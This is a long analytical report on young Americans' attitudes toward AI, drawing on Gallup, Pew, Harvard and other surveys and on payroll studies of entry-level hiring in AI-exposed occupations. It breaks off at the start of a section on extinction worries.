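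However, members of this group had the least concern about AI, the most trust in it, and a 44% chance of being more excited than concerned. "Relaxed" would be a better name for many of them. The analysis used six questions about specific worries, one about trust, one about regulation, and Pew's combined question. None asked separately about benefits, so the analysis could not have identified people with both high hopes and high fears. It does show that the oldest adults were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least worried group or the most alarmed one.

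*Conditional Values* (2026) describes a similar analysis by Shum and Lau, who divided people into enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive and found many who were not clearly for or against AI. People can be indecisive because they have strong mixed feelings or because they have hardly any feelings about AI, so this result alone does not show how many are ambivalent.

Studies of students confirm that young people can hold positive and negative views at once. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) found almost no relationship between Greek secondary pupils' attitudes to using generative AI in school and their anxiety about AI. If excitement and concern were also unrelated among Gen Z adults in the United States, about 27% would be both excited and concerned (0.35 × 0.78), near the middle of the range in Quinnipiac's data. The same assumption gives 28% for both Gen X and the Boomers.

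Positive and negative feelings about AI may not be so independent among heavy users. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), computing students rated seven emotions about generative AI separately. Between 57% and 62% of those in high school, college and university felt optimistic. University students who used AI more tended to be more optimistic and excited, and less worried and sceptical, so frequent use went with a more favourable view rather than with stronger feelings of both kinds. But computing students are hardly typical of their age group, and the study included no older adults for comparison.

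## Why young people keep using a technology they distrust

About half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use AI at least once a week, yet nearly twice as many feel anxious about it as feel excited. The users and the anxious are often different people. Daily users like AI the most in this age group, and those who never use it are the most hostile. Still, about three in ten young people use AI at least occasionally while feeling anxious about it, and they seem to have several reasons for continuing.

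### Gallup's surveys of Gen Z

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted from 24 February to 4 March 2026. Gallup's partners were the Walton Family Foundation, a charity run by Walmart's founding family, and GSV Ventures. GSV Ventures is a venture capital firm that works in education technology, according to The Star's *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it* (2026), so it stands to gain if schools adopt AI. This interest probably did not shape the results, since most of them are unflattering to AI. It gives more reason for caution about the report's advice that employers and teachers should give young people more structured practice with AI.

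Gallup recruits its adult panel at random and reached 695 of the youngest respondents, aged 14 to 18, through their parents, who were panel members. School students whose parents use AI often are much more likely to use it often themselves. If parents on the panel use AI more than other parents, the survey will overstate teenagers' use.

Gallup's previous wave, reported in *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 in March 2025. Both waves therefore cover people born from 1997 to 2012, whereas Pew's under-30 group gains new members over time. However, Gallup did not compare the same individuals.

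In 2026, 22% of the cohort used AI daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly and 20% every few months, while 19% never used it. The share using it at least weekly was 51%, compared with 47% a year earlier. The Walton Family Foundation (2026) presents this as a small increase, but Gallup calls use essentially unchanged. Gallup's reading is safer because the 4-point difference is within the margin of error for a change between the two surveys, which is about 4.3 points, based on margins of 3.6 points in 2026 and 2.4 in 2025.

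Feelings about AI changed far more than use of it. Gallup asked respondents whether they agreed that AI made them curious, anxious, angry, excited or hopeful. The table shows the percentages who agreed, overall and by how often they used AI.

| Feeling | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Weekly or less often, 2026 (estimate) | Never use, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | – | 49 | 69 | 48 | 28 |
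| Anxious | 41 | 42 | 28 | 41 | 60 |
| Angry | 22 | 31 | 18 | 26 | 59 |
| Excited | 36 | 22 | 44 | 19 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 27 | 18 | 38 | 15 | 2 |

The estimates for the people in the middle follow from the other columns. They make up about 60% of the cohort, so the share of them who were excited was (22 − 0.22 × 44 − 0.19 × 4) ÷ 0.60, or about 19%.

Excitement fell by 14 points in a year and hope by 9, while anger rose by 9. All three changes are well beyond chance. Anxiety did not change. Curiosity, which Gallup had not asked about in 2025, was the most common feeling, but it is not clearly favourable or unfavourable, because students can be curious about a technology that frightens them.

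### Who became less excited and who became angrier

Regular use did not prevent young people's excitement about AI from falling. Among daily users it fell by 18 points, from about 62% in 2025. Repeating the estimate for that year, when 10% of non-users were excited, gives about 37% for people who used AI weekly or less often, so their excitement also fell by about 18 points. Among non-users it fell by only 6 points, but it could not have fallen by more than 10.

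The rise in anger came mostly from young people who use AI less. Gallup found no significant change in anger or anxiety among daily users, who are only about a fifth of the cohort. Even if their anger had risen as much as everyone else's, it would account for only 2 points of the 9-point increase. The report concludes that negative feeling is rising "even among frequent users", but its figures for daily users show falling enthusiasm rather than growing anger.

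Some of the fall in excitement among daily users could be due to a change in who they are. If people who dislike AI have started using it every day for work or study, the average daily user will be less excited even if nobody's feelings have changed. Daily users grew from 19% to 22% of the cohort. If all the earlier daily users had continued and none of the new ones were excited, the excited share would have fallen from 62% to about 54%, less than half of the actual fall. Higher turnover among daily users could explain more of it.

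Gallup's data do not show whether use affects attitude or the reverse, but the link between them is much stronger there than in the national surveys of adults of all ages.

### Mixed feelings in the same person

Gallup's 2025 data are the best available measure of how many young people individually had mixed feelings about AI. *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17% felt at least one positive emotion (excitement or hope) and at least one negative one (anxiety or anger). Another 26% felt only positive emotions, 30% felt only negative ones, and 27% felt none of the four.

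So about one young person in six (17%) had both positive and negative feelings, fewer than a quarter of the 73% who had either. If the two kinds of feeling had been unrelated, slightly more of the cohort would have had both (0.43 × 0.47, or 20%). Most of the apparent ambivalence in 2025 was therefore disagreement between people. Gallup also counted anyone who agreed with a statement, however mildly, so fewer than 17% can have been ambivalent in the strict sense.

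The 2026 report has no equivalent breakdown. Among daily users that year, 44% were excited and 28% were anxious, so the share who felt both could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. If the two feelings were unrelated among daily users, it would be about 12%. The fall in daily users' excitement doesn't show how many had mixed feelings either, since some may have become indifferent.

Much of the disagreement over AI seems to be among young people who use it about equally often. In the cohort, differences between daily users, less frequent users and non-users account for only about a tenth of the variance among individuals in whether they felt excited, and about the same for anger. Finer categories of use would raise the figure somewhat.

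About 31% of the young people in the cohort felt anxious about AI but used it at least every few months. This is the share who felt anxious minus the anxious non-users, who made up about 11% of the cohort (0.19 × 60). By the same calculation, about 20% were angry about AI and used it. Only about 4% were angry and used it every day. The typical reluctant user turns to a chatbot once a week or less.

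### Useful now, harmful later

Young people may keep using AI because it helps with the task in front of them, while fearing what it will do over many years. If so, many should think both that AI is useful and that it will cause harm in the long run, and they do. In 2026, 56% of Gallup's respondents agreed that AI tools could help them work faster. When Gallup asked whether AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult in the future, 80% said this was very likely (34%) or somewhat likely (46%). At least 36% must therefore have held both views (56 + 80 − 100). At least 26% must have thought both that AI could help them learn faster and that it was likely to make learning harder.

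These shares are larger than the 17% with mixed feelings. Opposing beliefs about AI may be much more common than opposing emotions, perhaps because a student can expect a future drawback without feeling much about it now. The question about learning was also leading, because it described AI built for speed, which sounds like AI that skips the learning. Gallup summarises the answers as being about AI tools in general, which goes slightly beyond the question's wording.

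The trend over time is harder to explain this way. In one year, the share who thought AI could help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who thought it could help them learn faster fell from 53% to 46%. If people used AI mainly because they found it useful, some of them should have stopped, but weekly use did not fall. The people who changed their minds may mostly have been those who hardly used AI in the first place. Users may also have become less impressed with AI while still finding it useful enough to keep using.

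### The fear of losing skills

Fear of losing skills gives young people a reason to distrust AI and should, on its own, make them use it less, but frequent users share this fear. In 2025, 49% of Gallup's cohort thought AI would harm their ability to think carefully about information, and 22% thought it would help. Among daily users, 43% expected harm and 33% expected help. Daily users were 26 points more likely than the whole cohort to be excited about AI, but only 6 points less likely to expect it to harm their thinking.

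Daily users were more positive about AI's effect on other skills. More than half thought it helped them find accurate information (55%) and come up with new ideas (54%), although about three in ten thought it harmed each skill. They seem to see getting an answer from AI as different from working it out themselves.

Opinion about AI's effect on creativity has since worsened. In 2025, 42% of the cohort thought AI would help them come up with new ideas and 36% thought it would hurt. By 2026, more expected it to hurt (38%) than to help. The share expecting AI to harm their critical thinking fell 7 points to 42% over the same period, but Gallup describes this change as not significant. There is no sign that this worry grew, so it probably does not explain why excitement fell so sharply.

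Adults under 30 are also divided over whether chatbots help their creativity. In the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, a quarter of them, including non-users, said chatbots helped and 20% said they hurt, a difference that could be due to chance. In every older group, more people said chatbots helped than hurt, by 27% to 14% among those aged 30 to 49 and by 20% to 7% among those aged 50 to 64. Age made much less difference when Pew asked about productivity and relationships, so young people are not simply more negative about every effect chatbots have on them. They may differ on creativity because they are more likely to be studying or starting out in work, where they are still learning to write, draw or design.

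Older voters share the broader worry about thinking, though they are less likely to have interacted with AI. For *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI*, the Yale Youth Poll (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Both the younger group and the full sample worried most about false information made by AI and the loss of independent thinking. The younger voters were far more concerned than voters as a whole about AI's effect on the environment. Only 19% of the younger voters had never interacted with AI, compared with 41% of those aged 65 and over.

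Losing a skill could also keep people using AI. A student who has let a chatbot draft all her essays for a year will find it harder to write one alone, which gives her more reason to keep using it. The small follow-up study *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* is consistent with this, since its participants came to depend more on AI. Gallup's surveys cannot test the explanation because they measure expected harm, not whether people feel able to stop.

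### Expecting to need AI

Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher who worked on the survey, thinks many young people use AI because they expect to have to. He says a student who is nervous or angry about AI may still think she needs to know it for her education and work (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). He calls this "reticent acceptance" in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

About half of school students think they will need to know how to use AI after they leave school. In 2026, 52% thought they would need this if they went to college or took other classes, and 48% thought they would need it in their careers, compared with 47% and 45% in 2025. Gallup treats the 5-point rise as a real change, but it is within the margin of error for a change between the two years, which is about 6 points based on the published margins for school students (5.4 points in 2026 and 3.3 in 2025). Students'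 confidence in their own skills has clearly grown, however. The share who expected to know how to use AI in daily life by the time they left school rose from 44% to 56%.

Schools have become much more permissive about AI, which partly tests whether outside demands drive use. In 2025, 51% of students said their school had rules about AI, and 55% of those students said the rules allowed them to use it for schoolwork, at least sometimes. By 2026, the figures were 74% and 65%. The share of all students with explicit permission rose from about 28% (0.51 × 0.55) to about 48% (0.74 × 0.65). Over the same year, access to AI tools on school computers rose from 36% to 49%.

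Weekly use barely rose, from 53% among high school students in 2025 to 56% among the school students in the 2026 survey, who were all at least 14. Permission seems to have made existing use official more than it created new use. But expecting to need AI in five years differs from having permission to use it today, and could still be a strong motive. Gallup could test this by comparing students who dislike AI but expect to need it with students who dislike it and do not expect to need it.

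Work can explain only some of young adults' use. In 2025, 45% of Gen Z adults used AI at least weekly, but only 30% said they used it for work, so at least a third of the weekly users must have used it for something else, including college courses. Those with jobs are also increasingly doubtful about AI at work. The share who thought its risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% between the two waves, and in 2026 only 15% thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

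### Pressure from classmates

A student may also use AI because her classmates do. If a teacher marks essays against one another and most of the class writes with a chatbot's help, a student who refuses will spend longer on her essay and may still get a lower mark. So she might use AI even if she would prefer that nobody in the class did.

Some evidence suggests that students see themselves in this position. Walsh reports that 41% of school students in the 2026 survey thought all or most of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they were not supposed to. In 2025, the figure was 32% overall and 35% among high school students, who are the better comparison because the 2026 survey included hardly anyone of middle-school age. A rise from 35% to 41% is about as large as chance could produce.

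Students may be wrong about their classmates, and those who break the rules have a reason to believe that everyone does. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked about classmates because students might not admit to breaking the rules themselves, so the answers may partly reflect their own behaviour. The question also covers only forbidden use. The direct test of peer pressure would be to ask students whether they would give up AI if their classmates did, but nobody asked that. If peer pressure were strong, many students who dislike AI would say yes.

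About a fifth of the cohort never uses AI, so abstaining is possible. Unlike peer pressure, uncertainty about the rules discourages use. In 2025, 47% of students said they had wanted to use AI for schoolwork at some point but were unsure whether it was allowed. Families may influence use as much as classmates do. Gallup found that children whose parents never use AI are far more likely than others to use it rarely or never. That could reflect what is available at home, what parents teach, or attitudes that parents and children share.

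### Trust that depends on the task

Someone who distrusts AI as a counsellor may be happy to let it check her grammar. Between 3 and 7 November 2025, the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard Kennedy School asked 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 about such differences in its twice-yearly *Harvard Youth Poll*. The percentages below are from that poll (Harvard IOP, 2025).

| Task | Trust AI a great deal or a fair amount | Trust it not too much or not at all | Of which not at all |
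|---|---|---|---|
| Help with assignments at work or school | 52 | 46 | 23 |
| Teaching or tutoring | 48 | 49 | 26 |
| Medical advice | 25 | 72 | 38 |
| Chat and advice about personal life | 23 | 74 | 47 |
| Mental health support | 18 | 79 | 51 |

Young adults were nearly three times as likely to trust AI with an assignment as with their mental health. Trust was even higher among college students, at 63% for both assignments and tutoring.

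Young people trust AI with medical advice and emotional support at about the same rate as they use it for them. In Pew's February survey, 27% of adults under 30 used chatbots for medical advice and 20% for emotional support, while 25% of Harvard's respondents trusted AI with medical advice and 18% with mental health support. If the people who use AI for these purposes are also the ones who trust it with them, their use is much less puzzling. But Pew and Harvard surveyed different people, so those who use AI for therapy could in principle distrust it and be unable to afford anything else.

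In Harvard's survey, 35% of respondents said they regularly used generative AI such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. That is lower than Gallup's figure for weekly use, probably because people set their own standard for "regularly". More people trusted AI with assignments than used it regularly, so every regular user may have trusted it for that purpose. But at least 15% of young adults trusted it with assignments and did not use it regularly, so lack of trust is not the only thing that keeps people from using it regularly.

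Young people can also trust AI with a task and still prefer a person to do it. When Gallup asked them in 2025 which they would choose at the same price, only 18% chose an AI tutor over a human one, and 5% chose an AI doctor. Even among daily AI users, no more than 30% preferred AI for any of the five services listed. In 2026, 69% of employed young people said they would put more trust in work a colleague had done without AI, 28% in work done with its help, and almost none in work done by AI alone.

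A young person who asks a chatbot for medical advice may therefore be comparing it with a search engine or with no advice, because a doctor is expensive or has no appointments. Surveys about trust in AI rarely specify an alternative. This explanation fits the published figures better than the others because it doesn't require people to act against their own judgement. It doesn't account for people who use AI for schoolwork and trust it to do the work, but think relying on it is bad for them.

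### Fear for jobs and careers

Young people may also use AI while distrusting it because they think it is good enough to compete with them. Hrynowski suggests that anger has grown because AI is reducing entry-level job prospects, and he points out that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. *The AI Paradox* does not test this idea, but the age differences in its data are consistent with it. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter article about the same data, reports that people aged 14 to 21 used AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over and were less anxious about it.

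In 2025, 53% of Gen Z adults felt anxious about AI, compared with 21% of those still at school. Differences in use can explain little of this gap. Weekly use was 45% among the adults and 53% among high school students. In Gallup's data, even daily users were only 26 points less likely to feel anxious than people who had never used AI, so eight points more use would lower anxiety among the students by about 2 points. Looking for work could explain some of the rest, but the two groups also differ in paying rent, following the news and having finished school before chatbots arrived.

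Many young adults worry about how AI will affect their work. In Harvard's 2025 poll, 44% expected it to leave them with fewer opportunities, 14% expected more, 17% expected no change and 23% did not know. Expecting fewer opportunities was more common among women than men (48% against 40%), among Democrats than Republicans (52% against 37%), and among college graduates than people without degrees (49% against 42%). Graduates were also more likely to expect more opportunities (18% against 11%). In the same poll, 41% thought AI would make work less meaningful and 14% thought it would make work more meaningful.

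Harvard's most quoted result is that 59% of young adults saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, with 26% calling it a major threat and 33% a minor one. Outsourcing to other countries was close behind as a major threat, at 22%, and immigration was at 14%. AI was the most common worry of the three, but most young adults did not consider it a major threat to their own prospects.

These fears do not seem to stop people from using AI for work they trust it with. Among college students, 63% trusted AI with assignments and 45% expected it to take opportunities from them, so at least 8% held both views, and the true share is probably much higher. The views support each other, because a student who has seen a chatbot write a decent report in a minute has learned both that it is useful and that an employer may not need a junior analyst to write one.

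Students were worried about the job market in 2026 too. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) found in March and April that 70% of students at four-year colleges thought their classmates would have difficulty finding a permanent job after graduating. The question was about the economy and did not mention AI. Young people who blame AI for a poor job market may be partly right, but they would have reason to feel gloomy even without AI.

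Harvard asked about AI and jobs again in the autumn. In Harvard Gazette's *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, the director of the Institute of Politics says that 64% of young adults see AI replacing jobs as a serious threat to their financial security. This does not show a rise from 59%, because the earlier question was about job prospects and included minor threats. Other economic threats worried more people in the same poll of 2,024. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that rising prices and the cost of living came first, at 79%, followed by the power of large corporations and trade wars, both at 68%.

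The *Youth poll* by Axios and the research company Generation Lab found both familiarity with AI and fear of it. Of 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 questioned in late July and early August 2026, 71% felt at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, and 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month. Yet 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI.

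Both results are hard to interpret. The 71% includes anyone whose feelings had not changed, so someone who had always been uncomfortable with AI would count as "as comfortable". The 27% is a poor guide to how many jobs AI has taken, because dozens of people can know about the same redundancy. If every respondent knew 100 workers, and the losses were spread evenly, 27% of respondents would know someone affected even if only about one worker in 300 had lost a job to AI. Knowing someone affected may still shape attitudes more than the true number does. A young man who uses ChatGPT every week and has a friend who believes she lost her job to AI has good reason both to keep using it and to distrust it.

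## How age changes worry about jobs

Americans under 30 are more likely than those aged 65 and over to expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, and in most surveys they have become at least as likely as middle-aged people to expect this. However, workers in their thirties and forties are the most likely to fear losing their current jobs. Young people may worry less about losing a job than about never getting the one they trained for. That worry has some basis in payroll records, which show that employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

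### Forecasts of job losses in the United States

In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By June 2026, the share was 73%. Over the same period, the share rose from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over. Young adults were 8 points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to expect job losses in 2024, but about equally likely in 2026. The 10-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in 2026 is probably real, since its margin of error is about 6 points.

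Young and middle-aged adults both became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in Gallup and Bentley University surveys. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% among adults aged 18 to 29, and from 75% to 84% among those aged 45 to 59. The share of young adults who expected AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Young adults were still slightly less pessimistic than the average adult (79%).

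Young adults were clearly the most pessimistic in two other surveys. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share expecting fewer job opportunities fell with each older generation, from 81% of Gen Z to 57% of the Silent Generation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 and 50% of those aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. The older group was more often unsure, but excluding unsure respondents only narrows the gap from 19 points to about 16.

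CBS News (2026) found the opposite in its May poll with YouGov. Adults under 30 were the least likely to expect AI to reduce jobs (57%), and 21% of them expected it to increase jobs, about four times the share in Gallup's survey.

| Survey, 2026 | Expected effect | Youngest group (%) | Oldest group reported (%) | Most pessimistic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Fewer jobs, next 20 years | 73 | 63 | 30–49 (74%) |
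| Gallup | Fewer jobs, next ten years | 75 | – | 45–59 (84%) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Fewer job opportunities | 81 | 57 | Gen Z (81%) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative effect on employment | 69 | 50 | 18–29 (69%) |
| CBS News | Fewer jobs | 57 | 66 | 45–64 (70%) |

The CBS News result deserves less weight because YouGov's respondents are volunteers, but differences in wording may matter too. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", which someone looking for a first job might take to mean vacancies. Annenberg asked whether AI's effect on employment would be good or bad, so its respondents may have been thinking of pay and working conditions. In the two random-sample surveys that asked only about the number of jobs, by Pew and Gallup, young adults' worry has moved closer to that of older adults but has not passed it.

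### Forecasts of job losses in other countries

Young adults in several other countries are also more likely than older adults to expect job losses. In the Philippines, 36% of adults under 35 told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 11% of those aged 50 and over. Pew found significant age differences in 12 other countries, some richer (including Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden) and some middle-income (including India, Indonesia and Malaysia).

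Older people in these surveys are seldom more likely than young people to expect AI to create jobs, but they are more often unsure. In India, 35% of all adults had no forecast, while 33% of under-35s and 20% of people aged 50 and over expected fewer jobs, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*.

If uncertainty alone explained these gaps, older and younger people who had a forecast would be equally pessimistic. Older Indians would then be about 60% as likely as young Indians to have a forecast (20 ÷ 33), which is plausible in a country where 39% of adults had heard nothing about AI. Older Filipinos would be only about 30% as likely as young Filipinos to have one (11 ÷ 36). That seems less plausible, so older Filipinos with a view may well be less pessimistic than young ones.

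People who have heard a lot about AI are often less concerned about it in general, but in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, they are more likely to expect job losses. This helps explain why young people, who have heard more about AI, can be less worried than older people overall and still be more pessimistic about jobs.

The same holds between high-income and middle-income countries. Pew reports that the median share expecting fewer jobs was 55% in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones, where more people were unsure (34%, against 22%).

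People who expect job losses are also not always worried about AI overall. About seven in ten South Koreans expect fewer jobs, but 61% are equally concerned and excited about AI, and another 21% are mainly excited. That leaves at most 18% who are mainly concerned, so about half of all South Koreans must expect job losses without being mainly concerned.

### Fear of losing one's own job

In its spring survey, Annenberg asked people how worried they were about AI taking their job or reducing their hours. Only 8% of those aged 65 and over were very or somewhat worried, compared with 29% of adults under 30. But 73% of the older group said they were not working, so they had no job to lose. A fairer comparison counts only people with work, and on that basis about 30% of the older group were worried (8 ÷ 0.27).

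| Age group | Worried, all adults (%) | Not working (%) | Worried, those working (%) | Approximate margin of error, those working (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 13 | 33 | 9 |
| 30–49 | 44 | 8 | 48 | 6 |
| 50–64 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 9 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 73 | 30 | 13 |

The oldest adults worry less about jobs than the youngest, mostly because many of them are retired. The gap is 21 points among all adults but only about 4 among those working, which could easily be chance. The gap between the oldest adults and people aged 30 to 49 shrinks from 36 points to 18 when only workers are compared, so retirement explains about half of it.

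The remaining 18 points may reflect who is still working at that age. People over 65 who have kept their jobs may have unusually secure ones, and many could retire if they lost them. The Annenberg survey included fewer than 80 such workers, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

Among people with jobs, those aged 30 to 49 are about 15 percentage points more likely to be worried than those under 30, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Workers aged 50 to 64 fall between the two groups, but too few took part to show whether they differ from either.

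Quinnipiac asked employed people whether they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, and the pattern by age was less regular. Among Gen Z workers, 26% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 34% of Millennials, 25% of Gen X and 35% of Baby Boomers. The poll included only 800 employed people, so most of these differences could be chance. However, young workers were again not the most worried, and 53% of them were not concerned at all. Concern among all employed adults had risen from 21% to 30% in under a year.

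Young people's jobs may be part of the reason. Among white-collar workers, 32% were concerned, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. Only 21% of Gen Z workers used AI for their job, compared with 37% of Millennials. A young barista who hopes to become an accountant has little reason to fear that a chatbot will take her present job. But Pew found no such age gap in the use of chatbots at work, so this explanation is uncertain.

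Young adults are the most worried when the question also covers other people's jobs, as in YouGov's May question about jobs that respondents and their families depend on. A student with no job could say yes because she is worried about her father's job. Income may also contribute. Young adults tend to earn less, and 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

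Europe may differ from the United States here. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports that a European Commission survey found fear of job displacement highest among younger, poorer or less educated workers.

### Hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI

People starting their careers can feel secure in their current jobs but still fear that AI will keep them out of the jobs they want. No major poll has compared age groups on this fear. In Harvard's youth poll, 59% of young adults saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, but the poll had no older respondents. Employment records can at least show whether it has become harder for young people to start a career.

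The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They studied monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily large language models, the AI behind chatbots, could automate their tasks. Software developers, for example, are much more exposed than construction workers.

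Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and there was no sign of mass job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%.

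Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations were not losing their jobs more often. The rate at which they left or lost jobs fell at least as much as it did for young people in other occupations. This could explain why young adults worry less about their present jobs than people in their thirties and forties do, but are at least as pessimistic about jobs in general.

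The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified the occupations using data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used it to help with work they were still doing themselves. One possible reason for the declines is that AI is good at applying textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers. Experienced workers also have knowledge they picked up on the job, which is harder for AI to replace.

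### The dispute over whether AI is the cause

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used American unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that workers in each broad occupation would claim benefits. In the occupations most exposed to AI, that risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release later that year.

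Interest rates are a strong rival explanation, because the US central bank began raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues let the effect of interest rates vary with an occupation's exposure to AI, exposure after the release explained almost none of the remaining variation in unemployment risk.

Unemployment records miss many new graduates because they cannot claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. The gap opened months before ChatGPT was released, so the release cannot have started the decline.

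Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some differences between occupations began earlier, particularly during the pandemic. But they found that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the shortfall kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Their estimate hardly changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The data used by Frank and colleagues don't cover the most recent part of the decline, because they end in December 2024 for new jobs and October 2025 for unemployment claims.

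Differences in education between occupations are a stronger reason to doubt that AI is responsible. In firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed from 2018, youth employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut this difference to about 9 points, which is just within the range that chance could produce. In the larger set of firms followed from 2021, the same comparison cut the difference from 19 points to 6.

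Employers may therefore have hired fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be affecting graduate jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the decline, because national surveys show a smaller one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall.

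AI probably did not start the slowdown in hiring, but it is a plausible cause of some of the later widening, though neither team has measured how much. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) mentions remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff as other possible causes.

Employers' accounts are inconsistent. Qazinform's *AI squeezes entry-level job opportunities* describes an October 2025 study in which BSI, a British standards organisation, polled more than 850 business leaders in seven countries. Of these, 39% said their organisations had already used AI to reduce or eliminate entry-level roles, and 43% expected such cuts within a year.

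Finance.ua's *Компанії знову активніше найматимуть молодих спеціалістів попри розвиток ШІ* reports a later survey by the recruitment company AMS, in which 81% of 500 heads of recruitment planned to increase entry-level hiring over the next few years. Both findings could be true if firms cut jobs first and then hired for different work. IBM's head of personnel said the company planned to triple the number of young people it recruits, but that AI could now do most of the entry-level jobs that existed two or three years earlier.

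Neither survey is strong evidence of what firms have done. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing", and they can easily drop plans to hire.

### Whether young people's fears fit the evidence

Young people's pessimism fits the direction of the employment evidence better than middle-aged workers' does. Among people with jobs, those aged 30 to 49 worry most about losing them, yet experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have not fallen behind. Workers in this age group may be thinking of what AI will be able to do in a few years, or of how much they have to lose. A 45-year-old with a mortgage and children will probably fear even a small risk of redundancy more than a 23-year-old who can move back in with her parents.

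The size of the decline is harder to reconcile with young people's forecasts. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. A 21-point difference in growth therefore means about 12 missing jobs for every 100 that young people held then (0.57 × 21). Some of those who missed out found other work, and total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, most young workers have not lost or been denied a job because of it, though many will know somebody who has.

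The wider job market is also difficult for young graduates. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were in jobs that did not require a degree, according to newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*. Someone who has sent a hundred applications without getting an interview cannot tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or cautious employers. Since AI is the explanation in the headlines, surveys may record frustration with the whole job market as fear of AI.

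### Expected inequality

Americans under 35 are also more likely than those aged 50 and over to think AI will make the country less equal (56% compared with 38%). This gap was among the largest that Pew Research Center measured anywhere. The hiring evidence would give young people grounds for this view if AI favours experienced workers over new ones, but Pew did not ask people why they held it.

Politics explains only part of the gap. Young Americans are more liberal than older ones, and liberals were 31 points more likely than conservatives to expect AI to increase inequality. But for political views alone to produce an 18-point gap, the share of liberals would have to be nearly 60 points higher among the young (18 ÷ 31), and the share of conservatives lower by the same amount.

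Young adults fear inequality, but in YouGov's May poll they were also relatively optimistic about economic gains for everyone. These views can both make sense if people expect everyone to gain something from AI and the rich to gain the most.

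## How age changes worry about extinction and misuse

In 2023, young Americans were far more likely than older ones to worry that AI could end the human race, but by 2026 the age groups hardly differed. Worry about misuse doesn't follow a single age pattern. Adults under 30 are much more opposed to military uses of AI than older people are, and more likely to expect AI to make news less accurate. Adults aged 65 and over are more likely to be very concerned about faked videos, propaganda and crime. But most surveys find the youngest adults more pessimistic about jobs than the oldest.

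### Concern about extinction, 2023 to 2026

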